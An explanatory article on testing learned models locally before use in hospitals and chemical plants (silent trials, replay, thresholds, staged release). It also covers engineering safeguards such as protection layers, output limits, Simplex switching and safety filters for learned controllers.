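In November 2026, the trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that Evonik, a German chemical company, was using gray-box models at sites in Marl and Antwerp to recommend settings as feedstock and other conditions change. The models draw on more than a million precalculated simulations, so they can cover conditions that the plants have rarely or never experienced. After operators of one distillation process received a dashboard based on the models in late 2024, daily steam use fell by an average of 6% and the product stayed within specification. The figure comes from the company's own researchers and compares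 periods before and after the change, so other changes at the plant could have contributed. It also doesn't show whether a purely learned model would have done worse. Operators review the recommendations before acting on them, which limits the damage from a bad one.

Conventional controllers also suffer when a plant changes. Brandner and Lucia note that PID control assumes roughly linear behaviour and that model predictive control can deteriorate significantly when its model is wrong. To see why a fixed controller fails, suppose it corrects an error e once a minute by moving a valve by K·e, and the process responds with gain g. The next error is

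(1 − g·K)·e.

If g·K is 0.5, the error halves every minute. If the process gain quadruples, g·K becomes 2, and the error alternates between positive and negative without shrinking. Any further increase in the gain makes the error grow. This failure is serious, but operators can see the oscillation on their screens, whereas the biased soft sensor in the pressure example gave no such sign.

A fair test therefore compares a learned controller with whatever the plant would otherwise use, under the same changes. Brandner and Lucia combine learned and conventional control. They use reinforcement learning to tune an operating recipe and the PID controllers that follow it, while keeping the familiar control structure. In simulations of a polymerisation reactor, this performed nearly as well as optimal control.

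### The shortage of public failure data

Process engineers have no data on industrial failures comparable to the patient data available in medicine. Independent researchers could test Epic's sepsis model on hundreds of thousands of patients, and anyone who meets the access conditions can train a model on MIMIC-IV. Amblard and colleagues looked at ethylene oxide accidents, which have prompted several official reports, including one on a 2023 release of more than 14 tonnes in the United States. None of the reports included detailed readings over time.

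One study used a commercial process simulator to generate failures, simulating each type 125 times under randomly varied conditions. A system that learns explicit rules outperformed two standard machine learning methods on these data. But because the training and test cases came from the same simulator, the result doesn't show how any of the methods would perform in a real plant.

Some of the data shortage is unavoidable. Amblard and colleagues compare chemical accidents to airline crashes because, in both, data on a type of failure can exist only after it has happened, and may be incomplete even then. But companies collect extensive data on near misses, according to Sudarshan and Seider. If companies published more of it, researchers could at least check whether faults in real plants resemble the simulated ones.

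## Testing a model at the site before it is used

A hospital or plant can't be sure from results at other sites, or in a simulator, how a model will perform on its own patients or equipment, but it can learn a good deal by testing the model before anyone acts on its output. Staff write down what the model is for, replay past data through it, adapt it if necessary, set a threshold, run it in shadow mode and release it in stages. A plant can follow these steps in the same order for a soft sensor, but a learned controller needs different tests.

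### Writing down the intended use

The document should name the patients or operating conditions, the outcome and its definition, the action staff will take, and the lowest performance that would justify using the model. A hospital might specify adults admitted through the emergency department, with sepsis defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria. It might count only predictions made before the first antibiotic order, and require a sensitivity of at least 50% and no more than eight false alerts for each true one. A plant would list the feeds, production rates and instruments it expects, and say whether start-ups are included.

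Staff should write these criteria before they see any results. The AUROC in Berlin differed greatly between scoring methods, so a team that chooses its method afterwards can often find one that lets the model pass.

Defining the model's intended use broadly lets more patients benefit, but a good average can hide worse performance for some groups, such as patients admitted through the emergency department at Mass General Brigham. A narrow definition makes the test easier to interpret, though staff may later start using the model on patients outside that definition.

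*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) suggests looking for differences between the training data and the site by asking whether the way staff define or collect the data has changed, whether the patients are different, and whether doctors have changed when they order a test or what treatment they consider standard.

### Replaying past data

In a replay, the software scores the records of earlier patients, and analysts compare the scores with what happened to those patients. This covers thousands of encounters in a few days without risk to patients. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends starting with a replay where historical data exist.

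More years of records give more cases, but older ones may describe a hospital that has since changed. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe how EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, performed on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, showed no systematic decline, so an analyst who checked only that would have missed the error. Pooling all the years would have understated how large the error had become by the end.

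A replay can also overstate a model's performance by giving it data too early. Suppose a nurse draws blood at 9:00 and the laboratory reports the result at 10:30. If the database files the result under 9:00, the replayed model receives it 90 minutes earlier than a live model would. The error shows up later as a drop in performance between the replay and shadow mode.

A plant can test a soft sensor in the same way, against stored laboratory results. This doesn't work for a new controller, because the records show only how the column responded to the old controller's moves.

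### How much data the test needs

If a model flags a share s of n sepsis cases, the 95% interval around the measured sensitivity is approximately

s ± 1.96 · √(s(1 − s)/n).

For a measured sensitivity of 60%, this gives the following intervals. The last two columns show how many encounters a hospital would need, at the sepsis rates of Oregon and MetroHealth, to collect the number of cases in each row.

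| Sepsis cases | 95% interval | Encounters at 6.4% prevalence | Encounters at 1.8% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 1,600 | 5,600 |
| 200 | ±7 points | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| 400 | ±5 points | 6,300 | 22,000 |
| 1,600 | ±2.4 points | 25,000 | 89,000 |

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group. With 100 cases, a hospital would very probably notice that sensitivity was 40% rather than 60%, but it couldn't tell 60% from 55%. Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many cases.

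These figures assume independent cases, and related records provide less information than the same number of independent ones. In the first trial by Kwong and colleagues, 136 images of obstructed kidneys came from only 45 children.

A soft sensor needs less data to test, because each laboratory sample gives the size of the error rather than just whether the prediction was right. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, 100 independent samples are enough to estimate the bias to within about 0.06 points. A laboratory that tests one or two samples a shift would collect them in a few weeks.

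Sometimes a test produces no failures at all. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on p, which is approximately

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. To claim fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands, a site therefore needs about 3,000 clean demands. If one of them fails, it needs about 4,700 in total. A plant that needs a protective layer once in ten years would wait 30,000 years for 3,000 real demands, so its engineers have to create artificial ones.

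The rule is a useful check on perfect scores in small groups. In the second trial by Kwong and colleagues, the model had a sensitivity of 100% for girls, but only six of the obstructed kidneys belonged to girls. The rule is a poor approximation for so few cases, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39% on the share of girls' obstructed kidneys that the model would miss.

These bounds apply only to the conditions in which the trials took place. Suppose a model handles 3,000 demands without failure while a plant uses one feedstock, and the plant then switches 10% of its production to another. Because none of the trials used the new feedstock, they can't rule out that the model always fails on it, which would make the overall failure rate 10%, far above the 0.1% bound from the trials. The site may have good engineering reasons to expect similar behaviour, but it can no longer cite the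 3,000 demands as proof. Retraining the model also restarts the count, because the new version is a different function.

### Adapting the model

If the model performs poorly in the replay, the site can adapt it, but it can't use the same cases for both fitting and an unbiased test.

| Choice | What changes | What speaks for it | How a bad choice shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it as it is | Nothing | All local cases are available for testing, and results from other sites still apply | Poor ranking or wrong average risks in the replay |
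| Recalibrate | Two numbers that rescale the predicted risks | It needs little data | The risks look right on average, but the AUROC is still low |
| Fine-tune | Some or all parameters, starting from the supplier's values | The model can learn local patterns and keep much of its earlier training | Good results on the tuning data, worse ones in later months |
| Retrain | The whole model, fitted again with local data | It can adapt fully to local practice | The same drop in later months, and results from other sites no longer apply |

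Using the model unchanged can be reasonable, as the results of Epic's untuned model at Tufts Medicine suggest.

Recalibration usually takes the form

log-odds(new) = a + b · log-odds(old),

where analysts fit a and b to local outcomes. If b is 0.5 and a is zero, a predicted risk of 90% becomes 75% and one of 10% becomes 25%. Changing a then moves every risk up or down. Neither number affects the AUROC as long as b is positive.

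A hospital can't safely use these two numbers from other sites. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model of COVID-19 deaths that researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. On average, the number of deaths was 65% of what the model predicted. But the researchers expected that figure to be anywhere from 23% to 189% in a new cohort, so correcting by the average could make the predictions worse.

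*Evaluating Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Models in ICUs Under Distribution Shift*, a 2025 preprint, offers some direct evidence for choosing among the more ambitious methods. It compares them on 216,536 intensive care stays, 10,846 of which involved sepsis. The data came from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland (the HiRID dataset), a hospital in Boston (MIMIC-IV) and 208 hospitals across the United States (eICU). The researchers moved three types of neural network between these datasets, varying the amount of data from the new site. They tested direct use, fine-tuning, retraining and training on the new site's data alone, as well as two methods that use both sites' data. Fusion merges the two datasets and trains on the result. Supervised domain adaptation adds a penalty during training if the network represents patients from the two sites differently.

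Fine-tuning did worse than retraining, fusion and domain adaptation at every data size, although many earlier studies had relied on it. Retraining and fusion did best with fewer than 8,000 local stays or more than 32,000, and domain adaptation did best in between. The differences among these three methods were small. In one comparison, domain adaptation had an AUROC of 0.720, retraining 0.719 and fusion 0.712, and domain adaptation's advantage over fusion was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On these results, a hospital has good reason to compare fine-tuning with an alternative, but little reason to choose a complicated method because its AUROC is 0.001 higher.

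Local data can be scarce. At a sepsis rate of 5%, 8,000 stays contain about 400 cases. A hospital that fits the model on half of them has 200 left for testing, which widens the confidence interval from ±5 to ±7 points.

### Setting the threshold

Because the right threshold for Epic's model varied widely between health systems, a hospital should set its own. It can choose a threshold that reaches a target sensitivity or one that keeps alerts to a number its staff can handle, but it can't set the two independently. The Toronto team aimed for a sensitivity of 90% because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful. A busy ward may prefer to limit alerts.

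If the model's risks are well calibrated, the hospital can derive the threshold from costs and benefits. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true case and C the harm of acting on a false one. Acting is worthwhile when p·B exceeds (1 − p)·C, or

p > C / (B + C).

Van Calster and colleagues use the example of a doctor who recommends a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. By the formula, this doctor considers finding one cancer worth nine unnecessary biopsies. If the model's estimates are double the true risks, the doctor will recommend biopsies to patients whose true risk is 5%, unknowingly accepting 19 unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found.

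People soon complain about false alerts if a threshold is too low, but they may not notice if it is too high. Analysts should therefore choose the threshold on one part of the data and measure sensitivity on another.

### Running the model in shadow mode

Because clinicians don't see the predictions in shadow mode, alerts can't influence the diagnoses that the hospital later uses to judge the model.

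In a trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, Kwong and colleagues found a fault that their earlier test had missed. Their model used ultrasound images to predict which children with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, would need surgery for an obstruction. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions while the clinical team treated patients as usual.

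| Test of the image-only model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same data, after correcting the file format | 0.84 | 99% | 26% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining on both earlier sets | 0.92 | 99% | 52% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney. The patients were younger than those in the training data, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, so the team gave the model each child's age and the side of the kidney. The AUROC rose only to 0.51. The team then found that the original images were processed JPEG files, while the new ones were PNG files. Applying the same processing steps to the new images didn't help, but saving them as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.84. A hospital that retrained the model after the first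 result might have spent months trying to fix a problem caused by its file handling.

The corrected result on the first trial is somewhat optimistic, because the team had used the same patients to find the fault. The second trial, on 202 new patients, is the fairer test. The threshold also did not transfer well: it was meant to give 90% sensitivity, but gave 99% in both trials after the correction, with more false positives than the team had planned for.

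Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the trials reported the AUROC and similar measures, but far fewer reported checking the model's outputs against what clinicians found in the patients. An international project called CANAIRI is developing guidance, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*. *Artificial intelligence in context*, the commentary that introduces the project, says that a silent trial can also test data security, thresholds and how well the model fits into staff routines.

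The number of cases should determine the length of the trial. A hospital with 2,000 sepsis cases a year collects 100 in about 18 days and 400 in 73 days, plus the time needed to confirm diagnoses. A longer trial covers more seasons and gives a more precise result, but patients go without a model that may already be good enough.

Shadow mode can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody responds to them. It is even less informative for a learned controller. The software can record the valve positions the controller would have chosen, and engineers can look for absurd ones. But the column responds only to the moves the operators make, so nobody learns how it would have responded to the controller's.

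### Releasing the model in stages

A hospital might turn on alerts in one emergency department, then in a second, and only later on the wards. A wrong decision to use the model then affects fewer patients, and the departments still waiting provide a comparison. However, this also delays the benefits of a model that works. In the earlier example, a working model led to 140 more timely treatments in six months than no model, so an unnecessary six-month delay would mean about 140 fewer timely treatments.

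Each stage needs a stopping rule, written before the stage begins. Without one, staff tend to explain away each bad week, and the trial gradually becomes normal use. Suppose the hospital decides to turn off the alerts if the model flags fewer than 25 of the first 50 sepsis cases. A model with a true sensitivity of 60% would fail this test about 6% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 40% would fail it about 90% of the time. A stricter rule would stop more bad models, but also more good ones.

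### Commissioning a learned controller

Engineers can't see how a learned controller behaves without letting its actions affect a process, so they start with a simulated one. They should test disturbances that are rare in normal operation, such as noisy or drifting sensors, delayed signals, sticking valves and changes in feed, separately and together. They should also vary the simulator itself, so that the controller can't rely on every simulator error it has learned to exploit.

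The best-known industrial example is a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Almost everything public about it comes from the companies involved. Conventional controllers could not keep the liquid level steady while making the most of waste heat, so operators adjusted two valves by hand. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the company, which supplies industrial control systems, replaced this manual work with a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

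The controller first learned on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed its recommended valve settings into the control system, while engineers refined it using the plant's data and the operators' knowledge. Unlike in shadow mode, the column responded to the controller's choices, but the operators could still reject each one. The controller moved the valves directly only after this step, for 35 days from 17 January 2022.

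Operators were nervous about some of the model's moves, which they would not have thought of themselves. One of the plant's staff recalled several calls from operators asking whether they could stop the model. The operators could always return to the normal control system, and the plant's safety instrumentation stayed in place. An agreed rule for when to stop the model might have made the calls unnecessary.

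Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller ran without any problems for almost a year in total, through changes of about 40 °C in outdoor temperature, and that steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control. ENEOS Materials then adopted the controller permanently.

The plant's staff later rated the controller's reliability at 100%, which is more than the test can support. If failures occur at a constant rate, the 3/n rule puts the upper bound on that rate at three divided by the running time. Thirty-five days without a failure are compatible with a rate as high as one failure every 12 days, and a year without a failure is compatible with a rate as high as three a year. The companies' two accounts also differ on how the controller handled changes to the plant. According to the 2023 announcement, the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance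 shutdown. According to the later account, a new version began operating after that shutdown. Both may be true, but in that case most of the year's operation tested the new version and is weak evidence that the old one would have worked in the modified plant.

Yokogawa followed a similar sequence at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several learned controllers run the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with a liquid solvent called an amine. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, reports that engineers first tested the controllers in a simulator, against a wide range of disturbances and near operating limits. They then introduced the controllers one part of the unit at a time and left the plant's safety interlocks intact. Yokogawa (2025) reported initial reductions of 10% to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in power use, but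 said that a detailed evaluation was still under way.

Neither company has published which disturbances it simulated or what results would have made it stop. Another plant can copy the sequence of steps but can't tell from these accounts how demanding each step was.

### A formal rule for approving a controller

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) propose a rule for deciding from simulator results whether to deploy a controller, reject it, or abstain and use a conventional controller instead. They have tested the rule only in simulation, on a model of a paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process.

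The site starts with a "deployment contract", which states the mix of conditions the controller must handle, the largest acceptable share of failed runs (here 5%), the accepted risk of a wrong approval (10%) and the fallback. In these experiments, 70% of the conditions were normal and 30% were stressful. Each simulated run gets a score that combines how often the controller breaks its limits, how bad its worst results are and how long it takes to recover. A run fails if its score is below 0.8, and a controller is unsafe if more than 5% of its runs fail.

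The method chooses conditions that are likely under the contract, where the score is most uncertain, and where it is likely to be close to 0.8. Random testing wastes simulations on conditions that are obviously safe or hopeless. The method took 152 simulations per controller, compared with 280 to 320 for less targeted methods. A neural network then predicts the controller's risk, p̂, from the results.

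Since p̂ may be too low, Jang and colleagues add a safety margin q. They run the same procedure on 500 other controllers and use further simulations to label each as unsafe (y = 1) or safe (y = 0). For each one they compute the underestimate

s = max(0, y − p̂),

and set q to the 451st smallest of the 500 values. The rule for a new controller is then:

- deploy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05;
- reject if p̂ > 0.05;
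- abstain otherwise.

If the new controller comes from the same population as the 500, there is at most a 10% chance that its underestimate exceeds q. An unsafe controller can be approved only when that happens, so the probability of drawing and approving an unsafe controller is also at most 10%.

If the rule approves 40% of all controllers, this guarantee still allows a quarter of the approved ones to be unsafe. The rule can also become useless, because an unsafe controller with a predicted risk of 0.2 has an underestimate of 0.8, even if 20% of its runs do fail, as predicted. If 50 or more of the 500 controllers are like this, q exceeds 0.05 and the rule approves nothing.

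The proof assumes that the new controller and the 500 are interchangeable draws from one population, that the labels come from scenarios used nowhere else, that nobody adjusts the predictor afterwards, and that the acceptable share of failures is below one half. The first assumption is the easiest to break in practice. A developer who trains a hundred controllers and submits the one with the best simulated results breaks it, because that choice is biased and may favour the controller that best exploits the simulator's errors.

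In the experiments, 4.4% of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best competing method. The rule reached a definite decision in 88.6% of cases and abstained in the rest. When real conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, or to 9.2% if the researchers kept recalibrating. Abstaining also carries a risk. The fallback was a cautious form of model predictive control, and an ordinary version of it had a failure rate of 11.2% on the same measure.

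Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and recommend supplementing the rule with shadow mode and checks of the simulator. The contract may be the most useful part of their work for a plant today, because it requires engineers to write down the conditions their approval depends on.

### Validation elsewhere or repeated validation at home

Researchers disagree about how much a good result at another hospital should count. Youssef and colleagues argue for replacing external validation, which tests a model on patients from somewhere else, with validation at each site before use and repeatedly afterwards. They point out that external datasets are often chosen because they are available, and may not resemble the hospital that plans to use the model. Many models also use records of how staff deliver care, so Youssef and colleagues would question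 how a model that predicts readmissions could work equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. A local test also measures how staff respond to the model, which no outside dataset can show.

Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is ever permanently validated, but they call for more external validation at many sites, which can show how much performance varies. When the COVID-19 model was tested in 24 cohorts, the average AUROC was 0.77, and the expected range for a new cohort was 0.63 to 0.87. A hospital can use this range to decide whether a local trial is worth the effort.

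Outside tests can also expose shortcuts that a local test would miss. Van Calster and colleagues cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when researchers compared fractures with non-fractures in similar patients, and to 0.52 when they also matched details such as the scanner and the urgency of the order. A hospital that tested this model on its own images would have found it fairly accurate, and might have discovered the problem only after buying a new scanner. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, found that the AUROC often fell by 0.05 to 0.1 on outside patients, and that more than two thirds of the studies included no outside test.

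The two groups are closer than their titles suggest, since Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before use and monitoring afterwards. They still disagree about whether outside results should influence a hospital's decision once it has its own. The answer depends on how many cases the hospital has. Suppose that sensitivity at comparable hospitals averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and that a local test gives 50%. With 100 cases, the local test has a standard error of 5 points, and weighting the two sources by their precision gives an estimate of about 53%. With 25 cases, the standard error is 10 points and the estimate is about 56%. Outside evidence therefore matters most to hospitals with the fewest cases of their own, provided that the comparison hospitals are similar.

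Repeated local validation would be hard for small hospitals. One with 5,000 encounters a year and a sepsis prevalence of 1.8% sees 90 cases a year. It would need 13 months to collect 100 cases and more than four years to collect 400, by which time its patients or software may have changed. It may also have no analyst to run the test. Several small hospitals could pool their cases, but a problem at one of them might not show up in the pooled results.

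Even a very small trial can catch the worst faults. The Toronto model had a specificity of 69% in development, so it should have flagged about three in ten healthy kidneys. The chance that it would flag healthy kidneys in five unrelated children in a row was about three in a thousand, so a small trial could have revealed the file-format fault within days. A small hospital can rely on outside studies for the expected accuracy and use its first few dozen patients to check that the software is reading the right data.

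## Limiting what the model can do and providing a fallback

A site test covers only the conditions that occur while it runs, so a model that passes will still sometimes be wrong in use. Engineers therefore try to design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does little damage. In a plant, they can put other equipment between the model and the valve. A hospital can do something similar for a drug dose, but it has no obvious way to limit the harm from an alert that never fires.

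### Independent layers of protection

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, requires the safety system to be separate from and independent of the normal controls, unless those controls meet the standard themselves. It also forbids engineers from assuming that ordinary controls reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten. Both rules help keep estimates of accident frequency accurate. Engineers make these estimates by multiplying the rate of dangerous events by the probability that each layer of protection fails, which works only if the layers fail independently.

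Suppose a learned controller overheats a reactor once in ten years. Operators who hear the high-temperature alarm fail to stop the event one time in ten, and the safety system fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year,

or once in 10,000 years. Now suppose that the controller, the alarm and the safety system all read the same thermometer, which begins to read too low about once in 50 years. The controller adds heat because the reactor seems cold, and nothing else reacts because the reading looks normal. The accident rate is now at least 0.02 a year, 200 times the calculated figure. If the safety system has its own thermometer, the drift causes an accident only when that system also fails, at a rate of 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a year.

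A learned model can be the shared component too. If a plant sends a soft sensor's estimate to both the controller and the alarm, the alarm offers no protection against an error in the estimate.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report on learned models in and around safety systems. It lists ways to make redundant models less alike, such as using different development teams, training data, sensors and hardware. It also advises designers to prefer an architecture that tolerates a model's failure over relying only on a better model.

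### Limits on output and rate of change

The cheapest safeguard is a fixed range for the model's output u, with a limit on how far it can move in one step:

u_min ≤ u ≤ u_max and |u − u_previous| ≤ Δ.

A few lines of conventional code in the control system can enforce both.

In the earlier example of a distillation column, a fall in pressure made the soft sensor read one percentage point too low, and the controller cut the reflux until the true impurity was 3% instead of 2%. If each 1% cut in reflux adds 0.2 points of impurity, the controller had to cut the reflux by 5%. Limiting the cut to 3% would have stopped the impurity at 2.6%. The reading would have stopped at 1.6%, so an operator could see that the controller had reached its limit without reaching its 2% target. Without the limit, the reading would have matched the target and hidden the fault. However, the same limit wastes energy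 on days when an easier feed would justify a 5% cut.

A rate limit allows time to catch an error. At half a percentage point an hour, the full 5% cut would take ten hours, and in most plants a laboratory sample would reveal the error before then. But the column would respond just as slowly to a real disturbance.

Fixed limits are adequate only if every value inside the range is tolerable whatever the plant is doing. A cooling valve that is 30% open may be fine at 170 °C but dangerous at 195 °C. TR 5469 notes that simple limits are usually unsuitable for processes with inertia, because the danger depends on the state of the process, which does not respond at once to a new command. Tight limits also defeat the purpose of using a model, because the limiter ends up determining the output.

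### Watchdogs and a simpler controller

A watchdog is a timer that the computer running the model must reset at regular intervals. If a reset is late, the control system switches control of the valve to a simpler controller, usually a PID loop. This catches a crashed program or a broken network link. It does not catch a silent failure, where the model gives wrong outputs without raising an error, because the resets still arrive on time.

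Engineers can add a monitor that checks the model's inputs, outputs or internal state. For example, the monitor might compare the soft sensor's purity estimate with a rough one from an energy balance, and switch to the fallback if the two differ by more than half a point for ten minutes. The monitor can itself be a learned model, but then, according to TR 5469, designers have to consider how independent it is of the model it checks.

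Switching between controllers can itself cause problems. The integral term of a PID controller accumulates past errors, so a controller that has been idle for a month may move the valve abruptly when it takes over. Engineers avoid this by making the idle controller track the current valve position. An overly sensitive monitor may also switch control back and forth, so many systems return control to the model only after readings have been normal for a while.

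The fallback must also suit the equipment and its current condition. Turning off the power is safe for a heater but dangerous for a cooling pump. A PID loop tuned for a fresh catalyst may perform badly on an old one, and nobody will know until it takes over, so it needs regular tests like any other standby equipment.

### Simplex: switching while recovery is still possible

A fallback must take over early enough to work. The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s, combines a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a decision module that switches between them. The decision module hands over to the simple controller before the process leaves the set of states from which that controller can still recover it.

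Suppose a reactor must stay below 200 °C. Its temperature can rise by at most 4 °C a minute, the decision module checks it once a minute, and full cooling takes three minutes to stop a rise. In the worst case, the temperature climbs for four minutes after the last check that found it acceptable, so the module must switch at

200 − 4 × (1 + 3) = 184 °C.

Simplex does not restrict the learned controller below 184 °C, and nobody has to understand how the controller works. This makes Simplex especially attractive for learned models, which engineers can rarely verify.

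However, the figure of 4 °C a minute comes from a model of the process. If a new feedstock speeds up the reaction so that the temperature can rise by 7 °C a minute, the simple controller takes over at 184 °C as designed, but the reactor still reaches 212 °C. Setting the switch at 172 °C to allow for the faster rise would be safe with either feedstock, but would keep the learned controller out of a range where it might run the plant more efficiently.

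### Safety filters

A safety filter corrects the model's action instead of replacing the whole controller. *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review by the chief executive of STATE16 (Or, 2026), gives the standard form, in which the filter finds the permitted action closest to the one the model proposed.

Take a reactor with the same 200 °C limit. Its temperature is T now and will be T + 6 − 0.1·u in one minute, where u is the opening of the cooling valve in per cent. If the model proposes u_m, the filter solves

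minimise (u − u_m)² over u,

subject to T + 6 − 0.1·u ≤ 200 and 0 ≤ u ≤ 100.

At 198 °C the first constraint requires a valve opening of at least 40%. If the model outputs 30%, the filter sends 40% to the valve instead. An output of 55% passes through unchanged.

Suppose fouling reduces the true cooling effect from 0.1 to 0.08 °C per percentage point, while the filter still uses 0.1. The filter sets the valve to 40%, and the temperature reaches 200.8 °C instead of the predicted 200 °C. The filter increases the cooling in the next minute, but again too little. If the model keeps proposing less cooling than the filter requires, the reactor settles at 201.5 °C, above its limit, although the filter finds a solution every minute and reports no fault. If the cooling effect falls to 0.05, even a fully open valve removes only 5 °C a minute against 6 °C of heating, and no permitted action exists.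 Engineers need to decide in advance what the filter should do in that case, such as trigger a shutdown.

The filter fails here because its process model is out of date in the same way as the controller's. A filter is especially likely to share the controller's errors if its process model was fitted to the same plant records.

One remedy is to require the limit to hold for every plausible value of the uncertain quantity. If engineers allow for a cooling effect anywhere between 0.08 and 0.1, the filter requires 50% at 198 °C and keeps even the fouled reactor at 200 °C. If the exchanger is clean and the model keeps proposing too little cooling, the reactor settles at 198.8 °C, which is 1.2 °C further below its limit than necessary. The remedy works only while the true value stays within the range the engineers chose.

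Checking one minute ahead may also be too short-sighted, because a process with inertia can be beyond rescue before it crosses the limit. A control barrier function restricts how fast the process may approach the limit. With h = 200 − T as the remaining distance, the filter might require

dh/dt + 0.25·h ≥ 0.

The temperature may then rise by no more than a quarter of the remaining distance to the limit per minute, which is 2.5 °C a minute at 10 °C below the limit and 0.5 °C a minute at 2 °C below. TR 5469 describes such methods as a way to guarantee that a system stays in a safe region, provided conditions are no worse than an assumed worst case. They tend to be conservative and don't steer the process back towards safer conditions, so TR 5469 suggests using them to trigger conventional stabilising control.

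None of these filters can verify T because, as Or points out, a barrier function does not by itself establish that the state estimate is valid. If the thermometer reads 5 °C low, the filter will calculate an action that is permitted for a reactor 5 °C cooler than the real one.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

A model can also decline to give an output when its inputs don't resemble the training data. Checking each input against its usual range is easy but misses unusual combinations. Suppose that reflux and temperature on a column nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If z₁ and z₂ are their distances from the mean in standard deviations, a better measure of unfamiliarity is

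d² = (z₁² − 2·0.9·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.9²).

d² is about 4 when both inputs are two standard deviations high, but 80 when one is two standard deviations high and the other is two standard deviations low. If ordinary readings followed a normal distribution, about 99% of them would have a d² below 9, so the second case is extremely unusual even though each input is within its usual range.

Some systems abstain when the model's own confidence is low, which is riskier. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving confident but incorrect outputs, and that confidence needs careful calibration before it can serve as a probability.

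Abstention helps only if a shift changes the inputs in a way that the distance measure detects. In the pressure example, the controller restored the column's temperature to 100 °C, the most common value in the records, while the product was out of specification.

Abstaining also passes the hardest cases to the fallback. Suppose a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 60% abstains on a quarter of a hospital's 1,000 sepsis cases. If it would have detected the same share of those as of the rest, it now flags 450 cases instead of 600. The hospital benefits only if the model would have done badly on those patients, or if staff watch them more closely because there is no score. The screen should therefore show clearly that the model has abstained, since staff could mistake a blank field for a low risk.

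### Google's cooling plants

Google combined several of these safeguards in the controllers that cool its data centres. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind described the system in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018). The model they had introduced two years earlier recommended settings for operators to apply, while the later version applied them directly.

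Every five minutes, neural networks in the cloud received readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The software discarded actions it had low confidence in and checked the best remaining one against limits the operators had set. The data centre's local control system then checked the instruction against its own limits before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its conventional rules.

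Google also kept the controller within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings in exchange for reliability. It reported that energy savings rose from about 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months, so the safeguards were compatible with large savings. How much harm they prevented is unclear, because the companies did not report how often the local checks rejected an instruction or the fallback took over. The two checks were also not fully independent, because neither would help if both relied on the same faulty sensor.

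### Safe reinforcement learning for simulated diabetes patients

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether medical controllers that were safe for the patient they trained on remained safe for other patients. These controllers have run only in simulation.

Insulin lowers blood glucose, but the size and timing of the effect vary from person to person. Too much can cause dangerously low glucose within hours. The controllers recommended meals and bolus insulin, the extra doses people take to cover food or correct a high reading. The simulator covered type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump and type 2 diabetes with and without one, for children, adolescents and adults. It also allowed for patients who did not follow every recommendation.

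The researchers compared eight algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, which adds a limit on harm to the usual training objective:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ·Rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ·Cₜ] ≤ d.

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, Cₜ is a penalty for unsafe glucose or excessive treatment, γ is the discount factor, and d is the largest expected penalty the designer will accept. Even if training succeeds, the limit holds only on average and only for the simulated patient used in training, so it may not hold for someone who absorbs insulin faster.

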